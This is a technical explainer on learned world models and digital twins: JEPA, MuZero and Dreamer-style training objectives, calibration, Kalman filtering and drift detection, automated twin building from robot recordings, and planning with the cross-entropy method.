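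By late 2026, the recurrent network looked like the dated part of the design. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, had already listed several variants that replaced it with a transformer. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also switched to a transformer in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), arguing that the older architecture suits narrow environments but cannot fit the variety of the real world. DreamerV3 remains a common baseline.

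### Predicting the latent state itself

JEPAs do without the decoder. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduced the approach to two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=F(z_t,a_t)$$

In each training step, the encoder turns every frame of a sequence into a latent state, and the dynamics model predicts each next latent state from the earlier ones and the actions so far. Training then adjusts both networks together to reduce the sum of the squared prediction errors and the SIGReg penalty.

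SIGReg prevents collapse by pushing the latent states in a batch towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. This is hard to test directly in many dimensions, so the software projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each one are from a bell curve. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies this approach, since a distribution that matches the target along every direction matches it as a whole. If the encoder has collapsed, every projection is a single spike, and the penalty is large.

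Other JEPAs prevent collapse differently. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, 2025) hid parts of each video and trained an encoder and a predictor to infer the latent states of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The targets came from a second encoder, whose weights were a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. A stop-gradient kept training from moving the targets towards the predictions. This works in practice, but no proof rules out collapse. A third option is to freeze a pretrained encoder. Collapse is then impossible, but the latent state can never gain information that the encoder leaves out.

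*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second encoder in Meta's V-JEPA 2 with SIGReg. It matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation when both were trained on the same videos for the same number of passes. Much of the saving came from randomly discarding 95% of the patches in each clip, which also raised the encoder's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs from 33.9% to 47.6%. LeVJEPA is only an encoder, so a simulator built on it would still need a dynamics model that takes actions as input.

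JEPAs are cheap to run and can ignore details that nobody could predict. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large frozen encoders. A weakness is that its prediction is a single point. If four cyclists in five go straight and one swerves, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is

$$\hat z=0.8\,z_{\text{straight}}+0.2\,z_{\text{swerve}}$$

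This average may not match anything a cyclist can do, and it doesn't include the one-in-five chance of a swerve. *VJEPA* (2026), a variational version that is distinct from Meta's V-JEPA, predicts a distribution over latent states instead. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the evidence for it so far consists of theory and toy experiments.

### Several timescales: H-JEPA

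A model that predicts a tenth of a second at a time needs 100 steps to predict ten seconds ahead, and most of the detail at each step won't matter by the end. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by stacking several joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). The work comes partly from AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's start-up.

The lowest level is LeWorldModel. The second level takes every second latent state, encodes it again, and combines the actions in between into one "macro-action". It learns to predict its own next latent state with the same two-term loss. A third level does the same with the second level's states, so each of its steps covers four original steps. All the levels train together. During planning, the top level finds a rough route to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the target for the level below.

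The main test was a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the "ant", which the model observed only through images. The ant reached the goal in 18.0% of trials with one level, 39.3% with two, 73.3% with three and 63.3% with four. Higher levels retained information about the ant's position but not the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead.

In this maze, neither long steps nor abstract latent states alone account for most of the improvement. A hierarchy whose levels all shared one latent space succeeded little more than half as often as the three-level H-JEPA. The three-level model succeeded in at most 22.0% of trials when the team planned with only its lowest level but measured distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space.

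The benefit depends on the task. The higher levels discarded detail only where some parts of the scene changed at least about twice as fast as others, and the manipulation tasks showed little of this. The three-level model did badly on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, probably because the short recordings left it with only 58% of the single-level model's training transitions. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) later replaced the slow search for actions in a trained hierarchy with networks that propose them. In its own tests, this raised the three-level success rate from 58.7% to 80.7% in the ant maze, but only from 15.2% to 18.3% at best on Push-T.

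A subtler form of collapse appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained a model on DROID, a collection of real robot-arm videos in which the room, lighting and objects change from clip to clip. The encoder learned to represent the room but not the arm, and planning performance fell to zero. SIGReg did not prevent this because it measures how latent states are spread across a batch, regardless of their order in time. Latent states that encode the room are well spread because the rooms differ, and they are easy to predict because a room doesn't change during a clip.

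To fix this, the team added a third loss term, which trains a network to infer the action from two successive latent states. This forces the encoder to keep information about the arm. In traffic, it would force the encoder to keep information about the car's own motion but not about the cyclist, because the car's action can be inferred without the cyclist. With the extra term, planning with two levels worked better than with one on DROID, though the team only compared the planned paths with those of human operators and did not run them on a robot.

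*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a single JEPA both to predict the next latent state and to generate actions. It reports 46.2% success on long tasks, up from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs.

### Predicting rewards and values

A model used solely to help choose actions needs to predict only what those actions are worth. DeepMind introduced such a model, MuZero, in 2019. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state, and the dynamics model updates that state for each action. From each latent state, MuZero predicts only the reward *r*, the value *v* (the total future reward to expect) and the policy *p* (the probability of each action).

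In a training step, the software picks a moment from a recorded game, encodes it, and runs the dynamics model through the next five recorded actions. At each step *k* it compares the three predictions with targets:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\big[\ell_r(r_{t+k},\hat r_k)+\ell_v(G_{t+k},\hat v_k)+\ell_p(\pi_{t+k},\hat p_k)\big]$$

Here *G* is the final result in a board game, and otherwise an estimate of future reward based on the rewards the agent went on to collect. *π* is the share of visits each move received in MuZero's search. No term compares the latent state with the next observation. A constant latent state would still predict poorly, because it would be the same for winning and losing positions.

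This was enough for MuZero to master Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games without being given the rules. The model can ignore everything that has no effect on the score, but that may include things that matter for other questions. A driving model whose reward depends only on arriving on time without a crash may correctly predict that overtaking is worth more than braking, yet contain no usable estimate of how close the car will pass. This is a serious gap for projection, because the user usually wants to know what would happen, and may want to judge it by a standard that did not exist when the model was trained.

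Rare rewards are a further problem, since long stretches of recording then provide almost no training signal. TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated robots, reduces this problem by adding a JEPA-like term. Leaving out the weights of the terms, its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_k \rho^k\Big[\|\hat z_{k+1}-\mathrm{sg}(E(o_{k+1}))\|^2+\ell_r(r_k,\hat r_k)+\ell_v(G_k,\hat v_k)\Big]$$

where *ρ*, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The software encodes the first observation of a short sequence, runs the dynamics model through the recorded actions and adjusts the networks to reduce all three errors. The value target *G* is the reward plus the network's own estimate of the value from the next step on. The policy trains separately.

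Even with the added term, a model can support good decisions without having learned the dynamics well. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its dynamics model alone, the versions trained on images did much worse on two of three simple tasks. This approach to training makes most sense when the goal is fixed and feedback is frequent. Comparisons in 2026 still commonly used TD-MPC2 to represent it, including *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a software platform that runs competing world models on the same tests.

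### Generating the next frame

Generative models avoid both the averaging of JEPAs and the narrowness of MuZero by producing complete samples of the future. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains a network to turn noise into data. Let *x₀* be random noise, *x₁* a real frame or its latent state, and *τ* a number between 0 and 1:

$$x_\tau=(1-\tau)x_0+\tau x_1,\qquad \mathcal L=\|f(x_\tau,\tau)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2$$

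The network receives the mixture *x_τ* and predicts the direction from noise to data. To generate a sample, the software starts from fresh noise and takes small steps, each in the direction the network predicts.

The loss is again a squared error, but sampling produces one possible future rather than an average. Suppose the cyclist will be either one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability. When the sample is pure noise, the best guess of the outcome is the middle. As the noise decreases, the sample lies slightly to one side, the best guess shifts to that side, and the process ends close to one of the two possible positions. Different noise leads to different futures, ideally in proportion to their probabilities.

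Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, applies this to Minecraft. The team first trains an encoder and decoder to rebuild partly hidden frames, then freezes them so that training the dynamics model cannot make the latent states collapse. To train the dynamics model, they encode a clip, add a different amount of noise to each frame's latent state, and place the actions between the frames. The dynamics model then predicts each frame's clean latent state using only that frame and earlier ones.

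Speed is the main obstacle. A standard version with 64 denoising steps produced 0.8 frames per second on one H100 GPU. Cutting this to four steps raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second, but the Fréchet video distance, which measures how far generated clips are from real ones, rose from 306 to 875. A "shortcut" objective, which also gives the network the step size and trains each large step to end where two half-size steps would, lowered the distance to 329. Computing the loss on clean latent states rather than directions lowered it to 151, and weighting less noisy examples more heavily lowered it to 102. After further changes, the model reached a distance of 57 at 21 frames per second, just above the game's rate of 20.

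The team tested Dreamer 4 by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would often add a large structure that nobody had built. This failure is especially dangerous for projection because the generator continues with what usually happens instead of what follows from the player's action. Dreamer 4 still retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

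Google DeepMind's Genie models cover many kinds of scene instead of one game. Their controls were crude as of 2025. Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not compare Dreamer 4 with it. Google DeepMind released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, according to *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报). Developers can adapt NVIDIA's Cosmos generators to their own robots or vehicles. *SplatWAM* (2026) extends the methods beyond flat images by applying Dreamer 4's shortcut objective to the 3D Gaussians used in scene reconstruction.

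### How actions enter, and what to do without them

The simplest way to include an action is to feed it to the network along with the latent state, as DreamerV3 does. Transformers such as Dreamer 4 treat the action as an extra token in the sequence. In LeWorldModel, the action sets the scale and offset of the signals in every layer of the dynamics model. The action's influence starts at zero and grows during training, which keeps early training stable.

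Most internet video has no action labels. Dreamer 4 replaces missing actions with a learned placeholder. The team trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video and supplied the actions for only part of that time. They scored the predicted frames on two measures of similarity to the real ones, setting a model trained with no action labels at 0% and one trained with all of them at 100%. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% and 75%. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%. In another test, the team supplied actions only for the game's normal world, and the model scored 76% and 80% in two other worlds that appeared in its training data only as unlabelled video. The buttons do the same things in all three worlds, so this result shows transfer to new scenery more than to new physics.

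Another option is to infer the missing actions. For its earlier Minecraft agent, VPT, OpenAI trained a network on labelled play to infer the key presses and mouse movements between two frames. It then used the network to label 270,000 hours of YouTube video.

The original Genie of 2024 was trained without labels. One network receives the past frames and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes, called latent actions. A second network rebuilds the next frame from the past frames and the code. Eight codes can carry only three bits, far too few to describe a frame, so they are most useful when they encode what can't be predicted from the past frames. In a platform game, this is mostly the player's move. After training, a person can pick a code instead of pressing a button, and a small labelled sample is enough to match the codes with real controls.

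The same method could go badly wrong on street video, because the car's controls are not all that is hard to predict from earlier frames. One code might come to mean "the car brakes", another "the cyclist swerves" and a third "the camera shakes". Choosing the second code would dictate what the cyclist does, which the simulation should predict. Latent actions therefore work best in videos where one agent causes most of the unpredictable changes.

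V-JEPA 2 illustrates what pretraining on internet video adds. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of video. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a dynamics model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on top of it with less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model received each action as the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening from one frame to the next. The loss covered one-step predictions and a two-step rollout, so the model also learned to predict from its own output. Without further training, it controlled robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, and picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials.

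The V-JEPA 2 team ran the same test on Cosmos, which had learned from 20 million hours of video, after adapting it to the robot recordings. Cosmos moved the arm to a target in 80% of cases but never completed a pick-and-place task, and it took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. This suggests that more video does not by itself produce better control. However, the comparison is not a fair ranking of the two approaches, because the V-JEPA 2 team ran it, the version of Cosmos was from early 2025, and Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidate actions.

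Video seems to help a model most with recognising objects and ordinary motion, while the model still has to learn the effects of an agent's actions from recordings of those actions. The gain in recognition also levels off. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six classification tasks by one percentage point. V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to camera position. The robot's base was often out of view, which made the direction of a command such as "10 cm forward" ambiguous, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one.

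### Building in known physics

*Physically Viable World Models* (2026) points out that nothing in V-JEPA 2-AC explicitly prevents an impossible motion. Engineers who already know some of the laws that govern a system can build those laws into the model so that it doesn't have to learn them from data.

Conservation of energy is the classic case. In a Hamiltonian neural network, the network outputs only the total energy *H* for given positions *q* and momenta *p*. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

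$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=0$$

The two products cancel each other whatever function the network has learned, so *H* stays constant in a rollout apart from small errors due to finite time steps. However, *H* may not be the true energy. Keeping *H* constant helps when modeling systems with little friction, such as planets or a swinging pendulum, but it is wrong for a car that brakes or a cyclist who pedals unless the engineers add terms for the energy that enters and leaves.

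Conservation of matter is easier to apply widely. A model of air pollution can predict the flow between neighbouring cells of a grid instead of the amount in each cell. Whatever leaves one cell then enters the next, so the model can't create or destroy pollution. A looser method adds a term to the training loss that penalizes violations of a known equation. This works with almost any network, but it makes violations smaller without ruling them out.

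Symmetries save data. If turning the whole scene by some angle *R* should simply turn the outcome by the same angle, engineers can design the network so that

$$F(Rs,Ra)=R\,F(s,a)$$

holds exactly. One recording of a junction that runs north to south then covers junctions in every other direction. The symmetry has to be real, however. A mirror image of a road scene obeys the same mechanics, but in the mirror everyone drives on the wrong side, so a model with built-in mirror symmetry would mispredict the traffic.

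Hybrid models combine a conventional physics engine with a learned correction:

$$s_{t+1}=F_{\text{physics}}(s_t,a_t)+g_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

To train the correction *g*, the software runs the physics engine for one step from a recorded state, subtracts the result from the recorded next state, and fits the network to the difference. Suppose the engine predicts that a car will brake at 6.9 m/s² and stop from 10 m/s in 7.2 m, but recordings of this car with its worn brake pads show 5.9 m/s² and 8.5 m. The network only has to learn the 1.0 m/s² difference. That takes far less data than learning braking from scratch, which makes hybrids attractive for the digital twin of a single machine.

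The form of the correction still matters in conditions the training data doesn't cover. On ice, the physics engine might correctly predict a deceleration of only 1.0 m/s². A correction that learned on dry roads to subtract 1.0 m/s² would imply that the car never slows down. One that learned to multiply by 5.9/6.9 would give about 0.86 m/s², which is at least plausible. Both corrections fit the dry-road recordings equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge of brakes and tyres.

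Some engineers fit the engine's own parameters, such as friction, to the recordings instead of adding a free correction. This is easier with a differentiable engine, which computes how its output would change with each parameter. The Chinese company 飞捷科思 builds such engines. In its Fysiverse model of July 2026, by contrast, a physics engine calculates what will happen and a generative model then produces what it will look like, according to 科技日报.

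Building physics into a model helps when the equations are well known and data are scarce, or when the model has to extrapolate beyond its data. For extrapolation, the National Academies committee recommends a mathematical model at the core. Built-in physics adds little where no such equations exist. Mechanics limits how sharply a cyclist can turn at a given speed, but a model has to learn from recordings of cyclists to predict whether one will turn at all.

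## Building a digital twin of a particular object or place and keeping it current

A digital twin of a car needs parameters specific to that car, such as the force its brakes can still exert, and these change as the pads wear. Engineers usually first choose the decision the twin will inform, then choose the sensors, model the object's geometry and dynamics, and fit the model's parameters to measurements of the object. Once the twin is running, they correct its state with each new measurement, compare its predictions with the object's behavior, and refit or retire the model when the two no longer agree.

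### Choosing the decision and the sensors

The decision that the twin will support comes first because it determines how much detail the twin needs. In an early definition, Grieves required a full description of the object, from its atoms to its overall shape. The National Academies committee instead asks for a twin that is "fit for purpose", with enough fidelity for the quantities that matter and a cost that its users can accept. A garage deciding when to replace brake pads needs a model of friction and wear, and can leave out the bodywork. A car's software has only a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake, so a simple model may work better than a detailed one.

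Experiments can help determine how many sensors a digital twin needs. In *Variational Digital Twins*, Burnett, Nabila and Radaideh (2025) trained a network on temperature signals from an electrically heated test rig for nuclear reactors, then had it predict the signals of other sensors. They repeated this with fewer and fewer of the roughly 60 training sensors. The network was nearly as accurate with half of them as with the full set, but its errors grew quickly once they had removed about 40.

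Measurements also cost money and use bandwidth, so it helps to take them where they add the most information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues do this in *Twintinuum* for a twin that maps radio signal strength. They run its neural network many times with random parts switched off, and request real measurements only where the outputs differ most. This won't find every inaccurate area, since all the runs can produce the same wrong value.

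### Fitting the parameters

The geometry can come from design drawings or from scene reconstruction, and the dynamics from known equations, a trained network or both. Calibration then adjusts the parameters *θ* until the model *f* reproduces the recorded behaviour, typically by minimising the squared differences:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i,\theta)\big)^2$$

Here *x* stands for the recorded conditions and actions, and *y* for what the sensors measured.

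Calibration infers causes from effects. The National Academies committee warns that such a problem may have no solution, several solutions, or one that changes greatly with small errors in the data. A car's braking data, for example, can fit several combinations of mass and brake force. As long as the brakes rather than the tyres set the limit, deceleration equals brake force divided by mass, so a deceleration of 5.9 m/s² fits a 1,500 kg car with 8,850 N of brake force and a 1,600 kg car with 9,440 N equally well. Both combinations give the same stopping distance today, but a decision about replacing the pads depends on which is correct. More stops with the same load can't determine that, however many are recorded.

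The engineers then need either a load sensor or a prior for the load, based on what they already know. The committee notes that simple bell-shaped priors may not be good enough for high-stakes decisions, which often depend on rare, extreme values.

### Correcting the state with new measurements

Parameters such as brake force change over months, but the state changes all the time. Data assimilation corrects the state by combining the model's prediction with a new measurement, weighted by how uncertain each is. Suppose a battery twin predicts a cell temperature of 20.0 °C with a variance of 4, and a thermometer reads 23.0 °C with a variance of 1. Variance is the square of the typical error, so the model is typically off by 2 °C and the thermometer by 1 °C. The Kalman filter, the standard method for this, first computes a gain *K*, then the new estimate *x̂* and its variance *P*:

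$$K=\frac{4}{4+1}=0.8,\qquad \hat x=20.0+0.8\,(23.0-20.0)=22.4,\qquad P=(1-0.8)\times 4=0.8$$

The gain is the fraction of the gap between the model's estimate and the reading that the update closes. It is high here because the model contributes four fifths of the total variance. The new variance of 0.8 is lower than that of either source because the updated estimate combines two independent pieces of evidence.

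All this depends on the stated variances being right. Suppose the engineers set the model's variance at 0.04 when it is really 4. The gain drops to 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04, so the filter discards nearly all of the difference between the sensor reading and the prediction, and the estimate moves only from 20.0 to 20.1 °C. The filter's stated variance now implies a typical error of 0.2 °C, while the actual typical error is about 1.9 °C.

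The residual, the gap between the reading and the prediction, can reveal this mistake. Its variance should equal the sum of the two stated variances. With the correct figures, a typical residual is √5, or about 2.2 °C, so a gap of 3.0 °C is unremarkable. With the wrong figure, a typical residual would be about 1.0 °C, and a gap of 3.0 °C should occur only about once in 300 readings. If such gaps occur every day, the stated variance is too small.

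Overconfidence can also build up gradually. Between readings, the twin runs its model forward and should add some variance to its estimate, usually written *Q*, for the error this introduces. If the model expects a cell's temperature to stay constant and *Q* is zero, the variance shrinks with every reading, and after 100 readings the gain is only about 0.01. If the cell then warms by 3 °C, the estimate takes another 100 readings to close half the gap to the new temperature. With *Q* at 0.5, the gain settles at 0.5 and every reading halves the gap, though the estimate also picks up more of the thermometer's noise.

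A real twin has many variables, and an ensemble Kalman filter handles them by running perhaps 50 copies of the model from slightly different states. The spread of the copies gives the variances and shows which variables rise and fall together, so a reading at the battery's surface can correct the estimate for its core. The National Academies committee considers such methods a natural choice for twins, although using a limited number of copies introduces sampling errors. It is more worried that existing assimilation methods rely heavily on an accurate model. The model may be accurate when the twin is new and become inaccurate as the object changes.

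### Checking residuals and refitting

Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, tested continuous validation on a table-top crane that moves a small container. Their twin is a set of physics equations for the motion of the cart and the swing of the load. They recorded ten normal runs, computed several measures of the residuals, and set an alarm threshold for each measure at its highest value in those runs. They then imitated worn bearings by creating a mismatch of 2% to 20% between the top speeds of the model and the crane. They changed the model's speed because they couldn't wear down the crane in a repeatable way.

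The root-mean-square error in speed set off the alarm once the mismatch reached 5%, the same error in position at 10%, and in swing angle at 15%. The average relative error in position responded at 2%. One measure barely responded, although all of them had worked in a purely simulated test with a wrong rope length. Finding out which measures are useful evidently takes trials on the real object.

If normal runs are statistically alike, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the highest of the previous ten and triggering a false alarm under the threshold rule. For a harbour crane that makes 100 moves a day, that would mean about nine false alarms a day on each measure.

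When an alarm is genuine, the first remedy is to refit the model. Mertens and Denil estimated the top speed, whose true value was 0.282 m/s, separately from each of the 50 mismatched runs. The estimates averaged 0.294 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.024 m/s, so a refit based on a single run was typically off by nearly 10%, more than the smallest mismatches that set off the alarm. Starting the search from a lower speed brought the average to 0.279 m/s and reduced the standard deviation to 0.010 m/s.

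Sometimes no parameter values make the model match the measurements again, because its equations no longer fit. The crane model, for instance, leaves out wind, so it may be valid in a laboratory but not in a harbour. The engineers then have to find another model, which is much harder than refitting the old one.

Operators also can't experiment freely on a working object, which matters a good deal for projection. The crane has a job to do, so the residuals cover only the loads and movements of normal operation.

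### Physics, learned and hybrid twins compared

A physics model with fitted parameters needs little data, and a mechanic can interpret its parameters. For example, a drop in top speed points to the bearings. The model does poorly with effects that its equations leave out. A purely learned twin can pick up such effects if they appear in its data.

Burnett and colleagues built a learned twin of solar and wind generation in one zone of California's power grid. A recurrent network predicted power output from the last 12 minutes of weather data. The team trained it on one month, tested it on the next, retrained it on that month alone, and repeated this through nearly three years of records. Each update took less than a minute on a consumer graphics card. The network always received the actual weather, so the procedure tested whether its learned relation between weather and output was still current,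 not whether it could forecast a month ahead.

The solar predictions stayed accurate and were better than those of a network trained once on the full record, but for wind the network trained once did better. Burnett and colleagues attribute this to rare shifts in wind that a single month of data often lacks. Updating a learned twin on recent data can therefore worsen its predictions of rare events that will happen again.

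The core of their hybrid battery twin is an equivalent circuit, a simplified electrical diagram of the cell whose equations conserve charge. Three small networks supply the relations that the circuit doesn't specify, such as how voltage depends on the remaining charge. The team went in order through NASA's record of more than 750 discharges of one lithium-ion cell. After every ten discharges, they retrained the networks on those ten and predicted the voltage during the next ten.

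The mean squared error was 0.0045 V², against 0.0227 V² for the best of five versions trained only once. This is a five-fold reduction, although the paper's abstract describes it as an order of magnitude. More data did not help the fixed versions, since training on 500 discharges gave a slightly larger error than training on 300. The cell had aged, so old recordings no longer matched its behavior.

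Over the whole record, the error grew as the cell aged, though more slowly than for the fixed versions, and an occasional update led to large misses. In the examples the paper plots, the squared error barely changed, from 0.0019 V² early on to 0.0020 V² near the end of the cell's life, and the 95% uncertainty bands widened as they should. But both figures are far below the overall average, so other discharges must have had much larger errors. Burnett and colleagues suspect that ten discharges are sometimes too few to learn from. They also suggest refitting the circuit's physical parameters, which they had left unchanged.

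The comparison supports predictions about the next ten discharges. To predict at discharge 300 how the cell will behave at discharge 700, an operator needs a model of the ageing itself, because the later updates aren't available yet.

Hybrids suit batteries because the circuit laws are well understood but the ageing is not. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Digital Twin System* (ShakeriHosseinabad, Zareipour and Far, 2026) describes another hybrid, which combines a simplified electrochemical model with a network that estimates the battery's internal state. The National Academies committee reports that hybrid twins in aerospace use the learned part to analyse failures across many engines and the mechanistic part to look for the root cause. The committee also lists unsolved problems, including how to connect two kinds of model with different assumptions and scales.

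### Building twins automatically from robot recordings

Building a twin by hand takes a lot of skilled work. In 2026, several groups automated much of it for robotics. *WorldMirror* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a video of a robot arm at work and the recorded movements of its joints, both from the DROID collection. Working in fixed stages, an AI coding agent calibrates the camera, builds the supporting surfaces, generates a 3D model of each object, places the objects, and aligns the robot with the scene. It then replays the recorded joint movements, unaltered, in a physics simulator. If a stage fails its check, the agent looks for the likely cause, goes back to the stage responsible, and rebuilds everything that depends on it.

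To measure fidelity, Xu and colleagues checked how closely the rendered scene matched the camera image, how accurately the objects were placed, and whether the objects moved in the replay as they had in reality. They compared their system with RoLA, a 2025 method that builds a scene from one image, and with OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra.

| Measure | RoLA | GPT-6 Astra | WorldMirror |
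|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual difference from camera image (lower is better) | 0.506 | 0.606 | 0.427 |
| Overlap of object outlines (higher is better) | 0.232 | 0.598 | 0.469 |
| Error in object's final position after replay | 40.8 cm | 22.0 cm | 5.8 cm |
| Successful replays | – | 40% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra placed the objects more accurately, but its replays failed more often. A successful grasp depends on the shape of the contact surfaces as well as on the objects' placement. WorldMirror's visual match is also not close in absolute terms. Its signal-to-noise ratio of 13.57 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of about a fifth of the full brightness range.

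The replay score of 100% largely measures how well the twin fits the recording used to build it, because replay is one of the construction stages and the agent revises the scene when a replay fails. In one task that the paper describes in detail, the first replay did not move the object at all, and the system succeeded on the fourth. Objects with somewhat different weight or friction might pass the same replay but behave differently under another movement. A second recording from the same room, not used in construction, would be a stronger test. Xu and colleagues point out that they used few demonstrations and did not train any robot in the resulting scenes.

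World Labs went further in this direction after SceniX, a robotics simulation company, joined it in July 2026. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a "real-to-sim-to-real" process. The company captures a robot, its surroundings and a demonstrated task, rebuilds them as a simulation, varies the simulation in thousands of ways, trains a policy there and puts it on the real robot. To check that the simulation matches reality, it runs the same fixed sequence of actions in both and compares the sensor readings, the objects' movements and the task's outcome. This test is fairly demanding because the robot can't adjust its movements to make up for errors in the simulation.

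World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in simulation worked on real robots, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better. Renascence's *World Labs turns one real world robot task into thousands*, citing The Decoder, adds that five types of robot each ran for an hour without human help. World Labs has not published results for more complex, less controlled settings. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*, another automatic builder, is also judged by whether success rates in simulation rise and fall with those on real robots. This measure is the most relevant one for choosing a policy, but it is weak evidence that any single simulated grasp is accurate.

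### Why the twin and the object drift apart

A scene built from one recording shows a room as it was on that day. It becomes a twin in the National Academies' sense only if someone keeps updating it, and even then the match can worsen for several reasons that need different remedies. With a twin of a car, for example, worn brake pads mean the car itself has changed, and the engineers should refit the brake force. When tyres wear, the wheels get smaller and turn more often per kilometre, so a speedometer that counts turns reads too high. Refitting the brake force to those readings would make the twin worse. When the owner tows a trailer for the first time, the brakes and the speedometer may be fine, but nobody has tested the twin in these conditions. The residuals can look much the same in all three cases. An independent measurement, such as speed from satellite positioning, would at least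 reveal the speedometer's error.

Frequent updates can hide the problem. In the earlier battery example, ageing might make the cell warm by 0.2 °C more per step than the model predicts. With a filter gain of 0.5, regular readings keep the estimate within about 0.2 °C of the truth on average, so the twin looks accurate. But a projection 50 steps ahead has no readings to correct it, so it comes out about 10 °C too low. Accurate estimates of the present are therefore poor evidence that a twin's projections are accurate.

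In this case, the drift can be detected from the residuals, which average 0.4 °C instead of zero. Individual residuals typically scatter by 1.4 °C, so a single one is not enough to detect it, but the average of 100 is uncertain by only about 0.14 °C. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, describes drift detection as accumulating evidence over time. It adds that drift may be sudden, gradual or recurring, and that the pattern affects how to detect it and how to respond. If drift recurs every winter, a twin that doesn't retain what it learned the previous winter will need the same correction each year.

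An update can also make a twin worse, as some of the battery updates did. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), which concerns 3D printing, describes a way to test updates first. When the software detects drift, it retrains a copy of the model, and the copy replaces the live model only after passing a statistical check. The method assumes that drift is infrequent and that no second drastic change follows right after an update. These assumptions fail if a machine changes faster than its twin can collect data.

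The National Academies committee concludes that three kinds of checking must continue throughout a twin's life: verification (whether the code solves the model's equations correctly), validation (whether the model is accurate enough for its intended uses) and the measurement of uncertainty. New sensors, revised software or use for a new decision can make an earlier check obsolete, even if the object hasn't changed. For example, a car twin validated for scheduling maintenance would still need to be validated for emergency braking.

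Practice lags behind this advice. The National Academies report finds a lack of standards for reporting such checks and rates tools for tracking a model's update history as early-stage. Without that history, engineers who investigate a failed prediction may be unable to tell which version of the twin produced it. The committee accepts that careful checking will almost certainly slow development. It also expects that some changes to an object will be too large for an update and that engineers will have to redefine and rebuild the twin. The new model then needs its own tests, even if the old one had a good record.

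## Using a learned simulator to choose, train and test actions

Engineers use a learned model by feeding actions into it. A car's software can try out manoeuvres in the model while driving and carry out the best one. Its makers can also train a policy on simulated experience, or test a finished policy on thousands of simulated trips to see how often it fails. These uses differ in how soon real observations can correct the model's errors. When the car is planning a manoeuvre, new observations correct them within a fraction of a second. If a company trusts a simulated test and skips the road test, they are corrected only after deployment.

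### Planning by trying actions in the model

Planning with a model usually means model-predictive control. The software estimates the current state, searches for the sequence of actions whose rollout scores best, carries out only the first action, and starts again from the new sensor data. If the model wrongly predicted that the cyclist would ride straight on, the next frames show the swerve, and the car can still brake if there is time.

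The search needs a shortcut, because ten steps with only five options each already allow 9.8 million sequences. The cross-entropy method samples plans and gradually narrows the sampling. Suppose the car plans two seconds ahead in ten steps, each with a steering angle and an acceleration, so that a plan consists of 20 numbers. The software keeps a mean *μ* and a spread *σ* for each number and draws 500 plans from the resulting bell curves. It rolls out every plan in the model and scores the results, perhaps with points for progress and a large penalty for passing within 1.5 m of the cyclist. Then it takes the best *K* = 50 plans, the "elites", and fits the bell curves to them:

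$$\mu\leftarrow\frac1K\sum_{i\in\text{elite}}a^{(i)},\qquad \sigma^2\leftarrow\frac1K\sum_{i\in\text{elite}}\big(a^{(i)}-\mu\big)^2$$

The planner draws the next 500 plans from the new curves. After five rounds the spread is usually small, and the car carries out the first step of the mean plan. Choosing that step took 2,500 rollouts, or 25,000 predictions, so a slow model is of little use. V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans this way, needed 16 seconds per action.

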